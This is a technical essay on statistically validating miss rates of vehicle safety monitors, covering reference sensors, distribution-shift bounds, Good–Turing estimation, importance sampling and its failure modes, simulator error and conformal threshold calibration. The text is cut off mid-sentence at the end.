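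As with doubt about independence, confidence levels off below certainty. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that a monitor is good enough and a 2% probability that it is inadequate in ways the oracle never detects, no number of passed tests can raise that confidence above 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%.

### Reference sensors and human labellers

*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) gives an overview of how to validate the perception of automated vehicles and describes driving in real traffic as the most realistic test. To find perception errors, engineers compare the car's sensor data with a reference truth, which comes from very high-performance reference sensors and partly from people who label the recordings by hand.

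Such a reference can recognise almost all hazards and still overlook most of the monitor's misses. Suppose that, out of 100,000 hazards, the reference overlooks 100 and the monitor misses 10. If the two failed independently, the reference would almost certainly reveal all ten misses. But the same hazard can be hard for both to detect. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, for example, is hard to see for a camera, a laser scanner and a person watching the video. If eight of the monitor's ten misses are among the 100 hazards that the reference overlooks, s is only 20%, even though the reference recognises 99.9% of all hazards.

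Measuring s, the share of misses that labellers find, directly requires known misses, and a good monitor produces hardly any. Engineers can plant some by placing dummies at recorded positions, removing the monitor's responses from the log and asking the labellers to find the misses. If they find all 60 planted misses, s is at least 95% with 95% confidence. This result applies only to misses like the planted ones, so a test with dummies in daylight would be weak evidence of how well labellers find missed people in dark clothes at night.

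### Comparing sensors without a reference

In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) also try to do without a reference. They estimate each sensor's error rates by comparing several sensors that watch the same area. The engineers don't know whether an object is present at a given moment, only which sensors report one. A statistical model links the frequency of each combination of reports to the probability that an object is present, each sensor's detection and false-alarm rates, and the dependence between the sensors' errors. The engineers look for the values of these quantities that best explain the observed frequencies.

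This can work because each sensor's detections can be compared with those of the others. If the sensors' errors are independent and false alarms are negligible, sensor A's detection rate is the share of objects reported by both B and C that A also detects. On synthetic data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct error rates when the model adequately described the sensors' errors and the dependence between them. The method could thus use data from ordinary human-driven cars, which cover many more situations than a few test vehicles with reference sensors.

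Berk and colleagues say the main difficulty is checking the model without a reference. Three sensors can produce eight combinations of reports, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Even a model that assumes independent errors has seven unknowns (three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the probability that an object is present), so none of the seven numbers is left to test whether the errors are independent.

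For example, suppose that each of three sensors independently misses 1% of ordinary objects, but 1 object in 1,000 is invisible to all three. A model that assumes independent errors fits the sensors' data perfectly, because an invisible object produces the same readings as an empty road. The model implies that all three sensors miss one object in a million, but the true rate is about one in 1,000. Adding sensors makes the model easier to test but doesn't reveal objects that none of them can detect.

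*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (2021) used real data from five overlapping sensors and compared its method with a reference based on high-resolution LiDAR and human labels. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) still described obtaining a reference truth in field tests as a significant challenge. Comparing sensors can help measure frequent errors, but even a low rate of errors shared by all sensors could exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000.

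### Conditions missing from the test

A test with a perfect oracle can still give the wrong answer if it leaves out some operating conditions. Suppose that 1% of the example car's real hazards occur in conditions that the test did not include, such as snow, and that the monitor misses 10% of them. These hazards alone contribute

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

to the miss rate, or 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the limit, even if the monitor never misses anything in the conditions that engineers did test. In 100 million miles, the car would meet about 100 hazards in snow and miss ten of them. The limit allows one.

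A random sample of 30,000 real hazards would reveal the problem, because it would include about 300 in snow and the monitor would miss about 30 of them. But if the engineers tested only in summer, adding more summer hazards would never reveal it.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) shows how suddenly performance can change. In its simulations, an aircraft taxied along a runway while a neural network trained on images from clear mornings estimated its position from camera images. In each of 20 runs, it began to rain after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

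### Carrying a bound from the test to the road

If the test conditions differ from real operation, engineers need to know how much higher the real miss rate could be. Let t(x) be the share of hazards of kind x in the test, r(x) their share in real operation, and m(x) the monitor's miss rate for that kind. Then

p_test = Σ t(x)m(x) and p_operation = Σ r(x)m(x).

One approach is to add the difference between the two mixes of hazards. The real miss rate exceeds the test's by Σ [r(x) − t(x)]m(x). Since m(x) is at most 1, this cannot be more than the sum of r(x) − t(x) over the kinds that are more common in operation. That sum is the total-variation distance, so

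p_operation ≤ p_test + total-variation distance.

The other approach is to multiply by the largest weight. The weight of a kind of hazard is r(x)/t(x), its share in real operation divided by its share in the test. (Importance sampling uses the same weights to adjust individual results.) If no weight exceeds W, then r(x) ≤ W·t(x) for every kind, and

p_operation ≤ W·p_test.

The table shows both bounds for a test of 30,000 hazards without a miss, when 5% of real hazards occur in snow. Within each type of weather, the test hazards are assumed to be distributed as they are in real operation.

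| Share of test hazards in snow | Total-variation distance | Bound from adding it | Largest weight | Bound from multiplying by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1.25 | 0.000125 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.0401 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.049 | 0.0491 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.0501 | unlimited | none |

A distance of one percentage point makes the additive bound about 100 times the target. More tests barely lower the bound, because they reduce only p_test. The bound is useful only if the distance is below the target, and showing that can take as much driving as the original test. For example, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 real hazards occur in untested conditions, engineers would need to record 30,000 real hazards and find none in those conditions. Recording that many hazards takes 300 million miles of ordinary driving.

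Sinha and colleagues add this distance, plus a small correction for sample size, to the miss rate for which they calibrated their monitor. They note that bounding the distance tightly requires further assumptions. The distance disappears if the environment stays the same and engineers collect the data with the same control method and a supervisor that knows the system's true state, which is again a perfect reference.

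The multiplied bound is much more useful when the test includes every condition. If the largest weight is 5, engineers can compensate for it by testing 150,000 hazards instead of 30,000. But the bound fails if some real conditions cannot appear in the test, because their weight is infinite. If engineers know that these conditions account for at most a share u of real hazards, they can multiply by W for the remaining hazards and add u to the result. For the 1% of hazards in untested snow, this again gives a bound of about 1%.

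Simulation can create this problem for every hazard. If a simulator never reproduces the exact noise of a real camera, none of its images could have come from the road. The total-variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real images is then 1, and the largest weight is infinite, even if the simulator has the right proportions of snow and pedestrians. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic, and ask for a rigorous argument that the gap between simulation and reality has been closed. Engineers could, for instance, stage some of the simulated hazards on a track and check that the monitor responds as it did in simulation.

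### Extra tests for rare conditions

Bishop and Povyakalo derived the multiplied bound for nuclear protection systems, which face several classes of plant incident. If a class makes up a share pᵢ of real demands and the system has passed nᵢ tests of it, the 95% bound is approximately

3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

The class with the fewest tests relative to its real frequency determines the bound, because the results leave the most room for failures there.

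In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the classes are as common in operation as in the test, the bound is about 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the formula gives 0.051, which is 51 times as much, while the exact bound is 0.040.

Adding tests for rare classes is a remedy that takes little extra testing. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, the bound rises by a factor of at most about 2.3 if any one class becomes more common by ten percentage points. With 300 more tests of each class, it does not rise at all.

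The same approach works for the example monitor. If none of its 30,000 test hazards occurred in snow, and at most 1% of real hazards do, testing it on 300 more hazards in snow without a miss would restore the bound, since 3.0 × 0.01/300 is 1 in 10,000. A monitor that misses 10% of hazards in snow would almost certainly fail those tests.

Engineers can also reduce testing by using rough limits on how common each kind of hazard is. If none of the ten kinds can make up more than 20% of real hazards, 6,000 tests of each are enough, instead of the 30,000 of each that protect against any mixture. But engineers have to know which conditions matter. Berk and colleagues see this requirement as a limitation of both proving grounds and simulation, along with the difficulty of covering interactions such as spray in low light.

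### Kinds of hazard not yet seen

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses the gaps in a list of known hazards. It estimates the probability that the next hazard will be of a kind that has not appeared before:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of hazards observed.

To see why, we can remove one hazard from the sample and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. None will be if that kind appeared only once. Repeating this for every hazard shows how often a hazard's kind is missing from the rest of the sample.

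Suppose engineers record 30,000 real hazards and find 60 kinds that occurred only once. Good–Turing estimation puts the probability that the next hazard is of a new kind at 60/30,000, or 0.2%. If the monitor missed 10% of such hazards, they would add 2 in 10,000 to its miss rate, twice the limit. Good–Turing estimation cannot estimate that 10%, because it uses counts of hazards and not the monitor's responses. Without other evidence, a strict bound has to assume that the monitor misses every hazard of an unseen kind.

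The result is also an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. It is zero if no kind occurred exactly once, even though a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 hazards has a 5% chance of not appearing among 30,000. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) analyse the estimate's squared error. With many equally rare kinds, the typical error can be as large as 0.8/√n, or about 0.45 percentage points for 30,000 hazards. It is much smaller when few kinds are rare. If another 20 kinds in the example occurred twice, the standard error would be about 0.03 percentage points, which is still three times the monitor's limit.

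A kind of hazard that has appeared once is no longer new, but one example gives little evidence of how often the monitor misses that kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to all kinds with fewer observations than a chosen threshold. Engineers can use the result to decide where they need more data or where a system should not act.

Both estimates depend on how finely engineers divide hazards into kinds. They may soon have seen every kind on their list if all pedestrians count as one kind, but almost every hazard is new if each combination of clothing, distance and light counts separately. The observations must also be independent, because two clips of the same unusual obstacle would make its kind look less rare than it is. The count excludes hazards that nobody recognised.

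Good–Turing estimation applies only to the conditions in which engineers collected the hazards. A fleet that has driven only in summer may rarely meet a new kind of hazard, but it could still meet many new kinds in snow. Its operator has to collect hazards in winter too or keep the cars off snowy roads.

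## Estimating rare misses with importance sampling

If engineers know the weight of every scenario they tested, they can correct each result separately, which is less wasteful than multiplying the whole test result by the largest weight. In importance sampling, they draw scenarios from a distribution, called the proposal, that is deliberately weighted toward danger, and then weight each result by how often its scenario really occurs relative to how often the proposal generates it. Hazards then arise far more often than on the road but still count in the proportions in which this controller would meet them. Engineers can apply this method to whole simulated trips as well as single hazards.

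### The weighted estimate

As before, scenario x has the weight w(x) = r(x)/t(x), where r(x) is its probability in real operation and t(x) its probability in the test, here under the proposal. Let m(x) now be 1 if the scenario ends in a miss and 0 if it does not. After n scenarios drawn from the proposal, the estimate is the average

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)m(xᵢ).

The expected value of each term is the true probability p of a miss:

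Σ t(x) · [r(x)/t(x)] · m(x) = Σ r(x)m(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. This requires t(x) to be above zero for every scenario that can occur in reality and end in a miss. Otherwise, the sum omits part of p.

If each scenario is one hazard, p is the miss rate. If each scenario is a whole trip, p is the probability of a missed hazard per trip. In that case, engineers get the miss rate by dividing the weighted number of misses by the weighted number of hazards.

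For example, suppose a monitor scans an obstacle five times before it is too late to brake, and has a 10% chance of overlooking it in each scan, independently of the other scans. It misses the hazard if it overlooks the obstacle all five times, which happens once in 100,000 hazards. In simulation, a tester could raise the chance of overlooking the obstacle to 80% per scan. About 33% of the runs then end in a miss, each with a weight of (0.1/0.8)⁵, or 0.0000305. Multiplying the 33% by this weight gives 1 in 100,000 again.

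*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) models driving with randomness only in the perception system, such as whether it detects a vehicle ahead. Once the system detects the vehicle, the decision to brake and the effect of braking are deterministic.

### Relative error and the ideal proposal

An error of 1 in 10,000 is small when estimating a coin's chance of heads, but it is ten times a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. The usual measure of precision is therefore the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the miss rate p. For n unweighted simulation runs, it is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reaching 10% takes about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule of 10^(r+2) samples for a probability of 10⁻ʳ. The monitor with five scans would need 10 million unweighted runs, but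 only about 205 weighted ones.

An example with one random variable shows why importance sampling needs fewer draws. Suppose X follows the standard normal distribution and the monitor fails whenever X is above 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred at 4, half of the draws are failures. The weight of a draw x is e^(8−4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and falls quickly as x increases. The average square of a weighted result is e¹⁶ · P(X > 8) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.5 times p². Subtracting p² leaves a variance of 4.5p² per draw, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 4.5 / 0.1² = 450 draws.

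An ideal proposal would need only one draw. It would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in reality:

t(x) = r(x)m(x)/p.

Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly p. But writing down this proposal requires knowing p, which is what the tester wants to estimate. In the example with five scans, the ideal proposal makes the monitor overlook the obstacle every time, and each run has a weight of 0.1⁵, which equals p.

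### When more misses make the estimate worse

In both examples, the tester knows exactly where the failures are, but the monitor in the running example is harder to test. With the original controller, 0.5% of hazards are difficult, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 100,000 routine hazards. The table shows how many hazards engineers would have to test to estimate its overall miss rate of 1 in 16,700 with a relative standard error of 10%.

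| Share of difficult hazards in the test | Weight of a routine hazard | Weight of a difficult hazard | Hazards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (as on the road) | 1 | 1 | 1.67 million |
| 14% (about the best choice) | 1.16 | 0.036 | 370,000 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 0.01 | 565,000 |
| 90% | 9.95 | 0.0056 | 2.76 million |

The best mix reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 4.5, because a sixth of the misses occur in routine hazards, which are numerous and have no known feature that distinguishes the dangerous ones. A test with 90% difficult hazards produces about 150 times as many misses as a plain one, but its estimate is less accurate. Each routine miss in that test counts as much as 1,800 difficult ones, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a few routine misses happen to occur.

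In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) also warn, in general terms, that hitting the rare event more often does not by itself produce a better estimate than plain simulation.

These totals are for estimating the miss rate. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes fewer tests if the true rate is much lower, because 30,000 hazards without a miss are enough.

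### Searching for a proposal

Engineers usually don't know which scenarios defeat a monitor, especially if it contains a neural network. They can still search for these scenarios if they can score how close each run came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early application of this approach to complete self-driving systems, uses the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive as the score.

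The cross-entropy method moves the proposal towards failure in several rounds. For the failure X > 4, a tester could start with draws from the standard normal distribution. The highest 10% lie above 1.28 and have a mean of 1.76, which becomes the centre of the next proposal. The highest 10% of the new draws lie above 3.04. Their mean, weighted to match the original distribution, is 3.32. When the proposal is centred there, a quarter of draws exceed 4. The weighted mean of these failures is 4.23, which becomes the final centre.

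Adaptive multilevel splitting, which engineers also know as subset simulation, divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. In the same example, 10% of values exceed 1.28, 10% of those exceed 2.33, 10% of those exceed 3.09, and 10% of those exceed 3.72. Of the remaining values, 32% exceed 4. Multiplying these shares gives

0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

At each level, the tester keeps the runs that came closest to failure, makes slightly altered copies of them and discards any copy that falls below the level. If the samples at each level were independent, reaching a relative standard error of 10% would take about 19,000 draws. Copies of the same run resemble one another, so a real test needs more.

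*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with a model of perception errors trained on real sensor data. Its "temporal monitors" only score simulated runs against traffic rules and are not safety monitors. In its experiments, splitting did better than plain simulation and importance sampling. Importance sampling tends to do best when a single momentary error causes the failure, but driving failures often build up over a series of errors.

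The paper also warns that a proposal learned during the test may never converge to a good one, and that the resulting estimate's error can be unbounded. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners reported that they already used subset simulation, a form of splitting, but found it hard to apply to scenarios with very many variables.

### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

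A simulated trip has thousands of variables, because every surrounding vehicle makes a new decision several times a second. The trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If each of 1,000 decisions raised the average squared weight by 1%, that average would grow about 21,000-fold, and a few trips with huge weights would dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving nearly all of the surrounding vehicles' decisions unchanged. These vehicles normally follow a model of human driving fitted to recorded traffic. When a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network is trained only on these critical moments, which make up less than 1% of all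 time steps.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway, with a crash probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extended 30% to either side of the estimate. Plain simulation needed 1.9 × 10⁸ tests, enough for about 30 crashes. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 9.1 × 10⁴ on average, about 2,100 times fewer. That count doesn't include the training, but the same traffic also worked for a second car model without retraining.

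| Environment | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

To check the weighted estimate, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of the 400-metre drive and compared the results with those of 3.15 million drives in trained traffic. The crash rates and the mix of crash types and severities agreed within the precision of the test. But the plain simulations produced only about 37 crashes, so their crash rate had a relative standard error of 16%, and an estimate 20% too low could easily have passed.

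An earlier training method produced estimates that were too low. The traffic learned only from its own tests, so its training data never included crashes that required a manoeuvre it had stopped making. The training also rewarded low variance, which steered the traffic away from crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with traffic that made a hostile manoeuvre with a fixed probability of 1% at critical moments.

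They also tested a real car on two tracks, with virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million plain tests for each track. These tests used a simpler model of human driving, and the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio instead of detecting them.

All these figures are crash rates for a complete car, so they do not show how well the method measures a monitor's miss rate. A monitor that brakes in most emergencies might fail only when its own sensor does not detect something. Traffic trained to provoke crashes through hostile manoeuvres would not be especially likely to produce those cases.

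### Estimating a probability or only finding failures

Liu and colleagues used a similar method in the second part of their 2026 study to estimate a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the method is for very safe cars.

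During the laps, the testers also found faults they had not expected. In one roundabout, for example, the car sometimes got stuck while replanning its path around another vehicle. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Liu and colleagues choose hostile manoeuvres by calculating how likely a crash would be if a typical human were driving the car under test. This makes dangerous situations more common without requiring any knowledge of the car's software. But it doesn't make a situation more common if a human would handle it easily, even if the car under test always fails in it.

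Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in and added random errors to the position at which the truck perceived it. They compared plain simulation with two search methods:

- Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose perception errors that cause a collision while remaining as probable as possible.
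- Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of error sequences found so far.

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues don't weight the collisions back to their real frequency. The two searches therefore only find failures, and none of these percentages estimates the truck's collision rate. Only the plain simulations bound that rate, with a zero-failure bound of 3.0/2,000, or 0.15%, for this scenario and these errors.

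Finding failures still helps with repairs. Warner and colleagues grouped the error sequences from adaptive stress testing into three patterns, and each pattern caused collisions again when they applied it to similar scenarios. Such patterns could also serve as centres for a proposal distribution. However, four of the nine collisions found by diffusion-based sampling had become physically unavoidable, so not every collision counts against the software.

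In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from a language model. They alter the model's parameters so that the output becomes common, then weight each generated text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹.

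For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, importance sampling produced estimates from 128 samples of GPT-2, a small language model. In 95% of repetitions, the error was at most 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16. Plain sampling would almost never see such an event in 128 samples. But an estimate that may be 16 times too low can show that a system meets a limit only if the estimate is far below that limit.

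### Failures that the proposal leaves out

The main danger of importance sampling is that the proposal may concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. Suppose that in the example with the normal distribution, the monitor also fails when X is below −3.5, which has a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The total probability of failure is then 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The tester doesn't know about the second region and again takes 450 draws from the normal distribution centred at 4.

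About 225 of the draws will be failures, and the estimate will be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent relative standard error of 10%. The true probability is about eight times the estimate. The sample shows no sign of the mistake, because the chance that any of the 450 draws falls below −3.5 is about 1 in 70 billion.

The estimate is still unbiased because its rare, huge overestimates exactly offset the usual underestimates when averaged over all possible tests. In the extremely rare test that includes a draw below −3.5, that draw has a weight of more than 3.5 billion and raises the estimated probability to an impossible value of about 8 million or more. Reaching a true relative standard error of 10% would take about 9 quadrillion draws with this proposal, but only 380,000 with plain sampling.

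Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers a monitor that fails when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, for any k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred at γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 0.875. As γ grows and failures become rarer, two things happen:

- The true variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the failure probability, grows exponentially.
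- If the number of draws grows only as a power of γ, the estimate will probably be close to the probability of X ≥ γ alone, while the relative variance calculated from the sample grows far more slowly than the true one.

This matters little if k is above 1, because the overlooked region is then less probable than the known one, and the estimate is nearly right despite its enormous true variance. But if k is below 1, most failures are in the overlooked region.

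Methods that search for a proposal automatically can fail in the same way. Arief and colleagues tested several on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution covered only one region and gave about half the true probability, with an apparent relative error mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions worked well, but choosing two requires knowing, or guessing, how many regions there are.

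Helal and Elvira (2025) explain in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that some methods can settle on one region because they move a single proposal to the best sample found so far. Helal and Elvira instead update several proposals at once, which makes the search more likely to find separate regions but does not guarantee that it finds them all.

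If the tester knew about both regions, they could centre half the proposal's draws at 4 and half at −3.5, and would need only about 680 draws. Without that knowledge, the tester could take half the draws from the real distribution. A failure below −3.5 would then have a weight of about 2 instead of several billion. But the tester would need about 26,000 draws in total for a 95% chance of seeing one, because these failures would turn up only at their natural frequency.

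### Estimating an upper bound instead

Arief and colleagues' remedy is to deliberately overestimate the failure probability. In the first stage, they simulate scenarios chosen by any search method and record which were safe. They then count every scenario as a failure unless the safe ones show that it must be safe too. In the second stage, they use importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged set of failures.

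Deciding that an untested scenario is safe requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario ends in failure, so does every scenario at least as extreme in each variable. Under this assumption, an untested scenario is safe if it is no more extreme in any variable than a scenario already known to be safe.

In the normal distribution example, suppose the tester has seen safe results up to 3.9 on one side and down to −3.2 on the other. Counting everything outside this range as a failure gives an upper bound of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 2.8 times the true probability. If the tester had explored the negative side only down to −1, the bound would be 16%. Poor exploration therefore makes the bound too high to be useful, but does not make it underestimate the failure probability.

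With many variables, the boundary of the enlarged set is very jagged. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and adjust its threshold so that the set still includes every scenario not known to be safe. They then find the most probable point in each part of the set and centre one component of the proposal on each. In a simulation of one car following another, the smoother set had 42 such points, compared with 5,644 for the jagged one.

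The guarantee also assumes that the scenario variables follow a normal distribution, although Arief and colleagues expect the method to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and to other distributions without heavy tails. The monotonicity assumption is harder to justify for a monitor. It is plausible for braking, since a shorter gap or a higher speed makes a crash harder to avoid, but perception does not follow such an order. A monitor might detect a pedestrian at 15 and 25 metres but miss the same pedestrian at 20, for example because of a reflection. Under the monotonicity assumption, the method would then wrongly count the 20-metre case as safe.

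### Guarantees for a finite number of tests

An estimate with a standard error is not an upper confidence bound. Ray and Thakkar point out that research on rare events usually gives only a single estimate or an interval that becomes accurate as the sample grows. For a safety claim, they require an upper confidence bound that holds for the number of tests actually run and, as with confidence sequences, whenever testing might stop.

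Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound for a fixed number of tests. They draw a share α of the scenarios from a dangerous distribution and the rest from the real one. Since t(x) is then at least (1 − α)r(x), no weight can exceed

W = 1/(1 − α).

With half of the tests drawn from each distribution, for example, the largest possible weight is 2. Let V be the sample variance of the weighted results. The true failure probability is then, with 95% confidence, at most

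weighted average + √(2V · ln 40 / n) + 7W · ln 40 / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term shrinks when the proposal matches the failures well. The last term covers the possibility that the sample contains no example of some important failure, and it is about 8.6W/n even if the tests produce no failures.

For the example monitor, the last term alone stays above the limit of 1 in 10,000 until engineers have run at least 86,000 tests, whereas a monitor far better than the limit can pass the plain zero-miss test with 30,000. The weighted bound is more useful for a monitor close to the limit. If the miss rate were 80% of the limit and 15% of the tests came from an ideal dangerous distribution, about 540,000 weighted tests would be enough, while a plain test would need about 1.4 million to give this monitor an 80% chance of passing.

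Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on much more common failures. For a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million weighted tests gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain tests. The dangerous distribution did not cover all the drone's failures, but the bound stayed valid because a share of the tests were plain.

*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) handles extreme weights by bounding the error for the case where all draws fall in a region with moderate weights, and shows that this case is very probable. The bound depends on the number of variables, the distance to the failure region and the shape of that region's boundary. Engineers who test a monitor as a black box usually know only the number of variables.

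### No misses in a dangerous test

Passing 30,000 deliberately dangerous hazards without a miss is stronger evidence for a monitor than passing 30,000 ordinary ones only if its misses occur mainly in the situations that the test made more common. In the example with the normal distribution, a monitor that failed only below −3.5 would almost certainly pass a billion draws centred at 4.

When there are no misses to weight individually, a strict bound must use the largest weight. If half the tests come from the real distribution, this weight can be almost 2, so the example monitor needs up to 60,000 hazards. If the weights have no upper limit, there may be no useful bound.

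For any proposal, the largest weight is at least 1, because r and t both add up to 1. Without further information, the strict bound after n tests with no misses is therefore never lower than 3.0/n.

Engineers can run fewer tests only if they know something about where misses can occur. For example, if they could prove that the monitor handles every routine hazard, they would only have to test the difficult ones. These make up 0.5% of hazards, so each would have a weight of 0.005. Testing 150 of them without a miss would then be enough to put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1 in 10,000, since 3.0 × 0.005/150 = 0.0001. But this test would not detect any misses among routine hazards.

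### Errors in the simulator

The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased assumes the real probabilities r(x) are known. In practice, they come from a model of traffic and sensors. If the model is wrong, the estimate approaches the wrong number, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

The monitor with five scans shows how large the error can be. The simulator treated the scans as independent, which gave a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose that the monitor does overlook the obstacle in 10% of scans, but that after overlooking it once, it has a 50% chance of overlooking it again in the next scan. The true miss rate is then

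0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625,

or 625 times the estimate. A test that measured only how often single scans fail would find nothing wrong with the simulator.

Warner and colleagues assume sensor errors as large as the truck's specification allows, so that they don't have to measure real ones. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model draws the error at each time step separately. A misaligned sensor might shift every position in the same direction by an ordinary amount, and the model would assign that pattern an extremely low probability. Limiting the size of each error is therefore not enough to ensure that the model doesn't underestimate the risk.

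Traffic models have similar problems. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The rates agree partly because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers make various errors until the mix of crashes matched the real one. The agreement also doesn't show how people would react to a self-driving car that brakes in unusual ways. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding vehicles, so its estimated crash rate includes no crashes caused by perception errors. They name sensor simulation and realistic human behaviour as the two main gaps between their tests and real driving.

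Engineers can add an allowance for these gaps. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) adds the largest possible difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities to the simulated probability. As with the total-variation distance, more simulations cannot bring the bound below that difference. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) compares a simulation of each component with measurements and carries the errors through to an upper bound on the whole system's failure probability. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data, and its comparison table uses a system with a true failure rate of 1%.

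Measuring the difference between simulated and real rates directly requires road data. In a worked example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). The simulator fails because they require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), and they accept it for a larger test of 50,000 scenarios.

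A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 200 times the example monitor's limit of 1 in 10,000. Reducing the tolerance to that limit would take at least about as many real hazards as testing the monitor directly.

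## Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate

The methods so far test a finished monitor. But many monitors calculate a danger score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold that engineers can still adjust. Conformal calibration uses the scores of known hazards to set this threshold so that the monitor misses a new hazard with at most a chosen probability ε. It seems to need much less data than a zero-miss test.

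### Ranking the known hazards

Suppose a monitor predicts how close the nearest vehicle will come in the next few seconds, and raises the alarm if the predicted gap is at or below a threshold. Engineers collect 19 situations that turned out to be hazardous and look up the gap the monitor predicted in each. They set the threshold at the largest of these, 12 metres. The monitor will then miss a new hazard only if it predicts a larger gap than it did for any of the 19.

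The new hazard brings the total to 20. If nothing sets it apart from the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest predicted gap, so the probability of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, whether the predictions are good or bad.

With n known hazards and the threshold at the kth largest gap, the probability of a miss is at most

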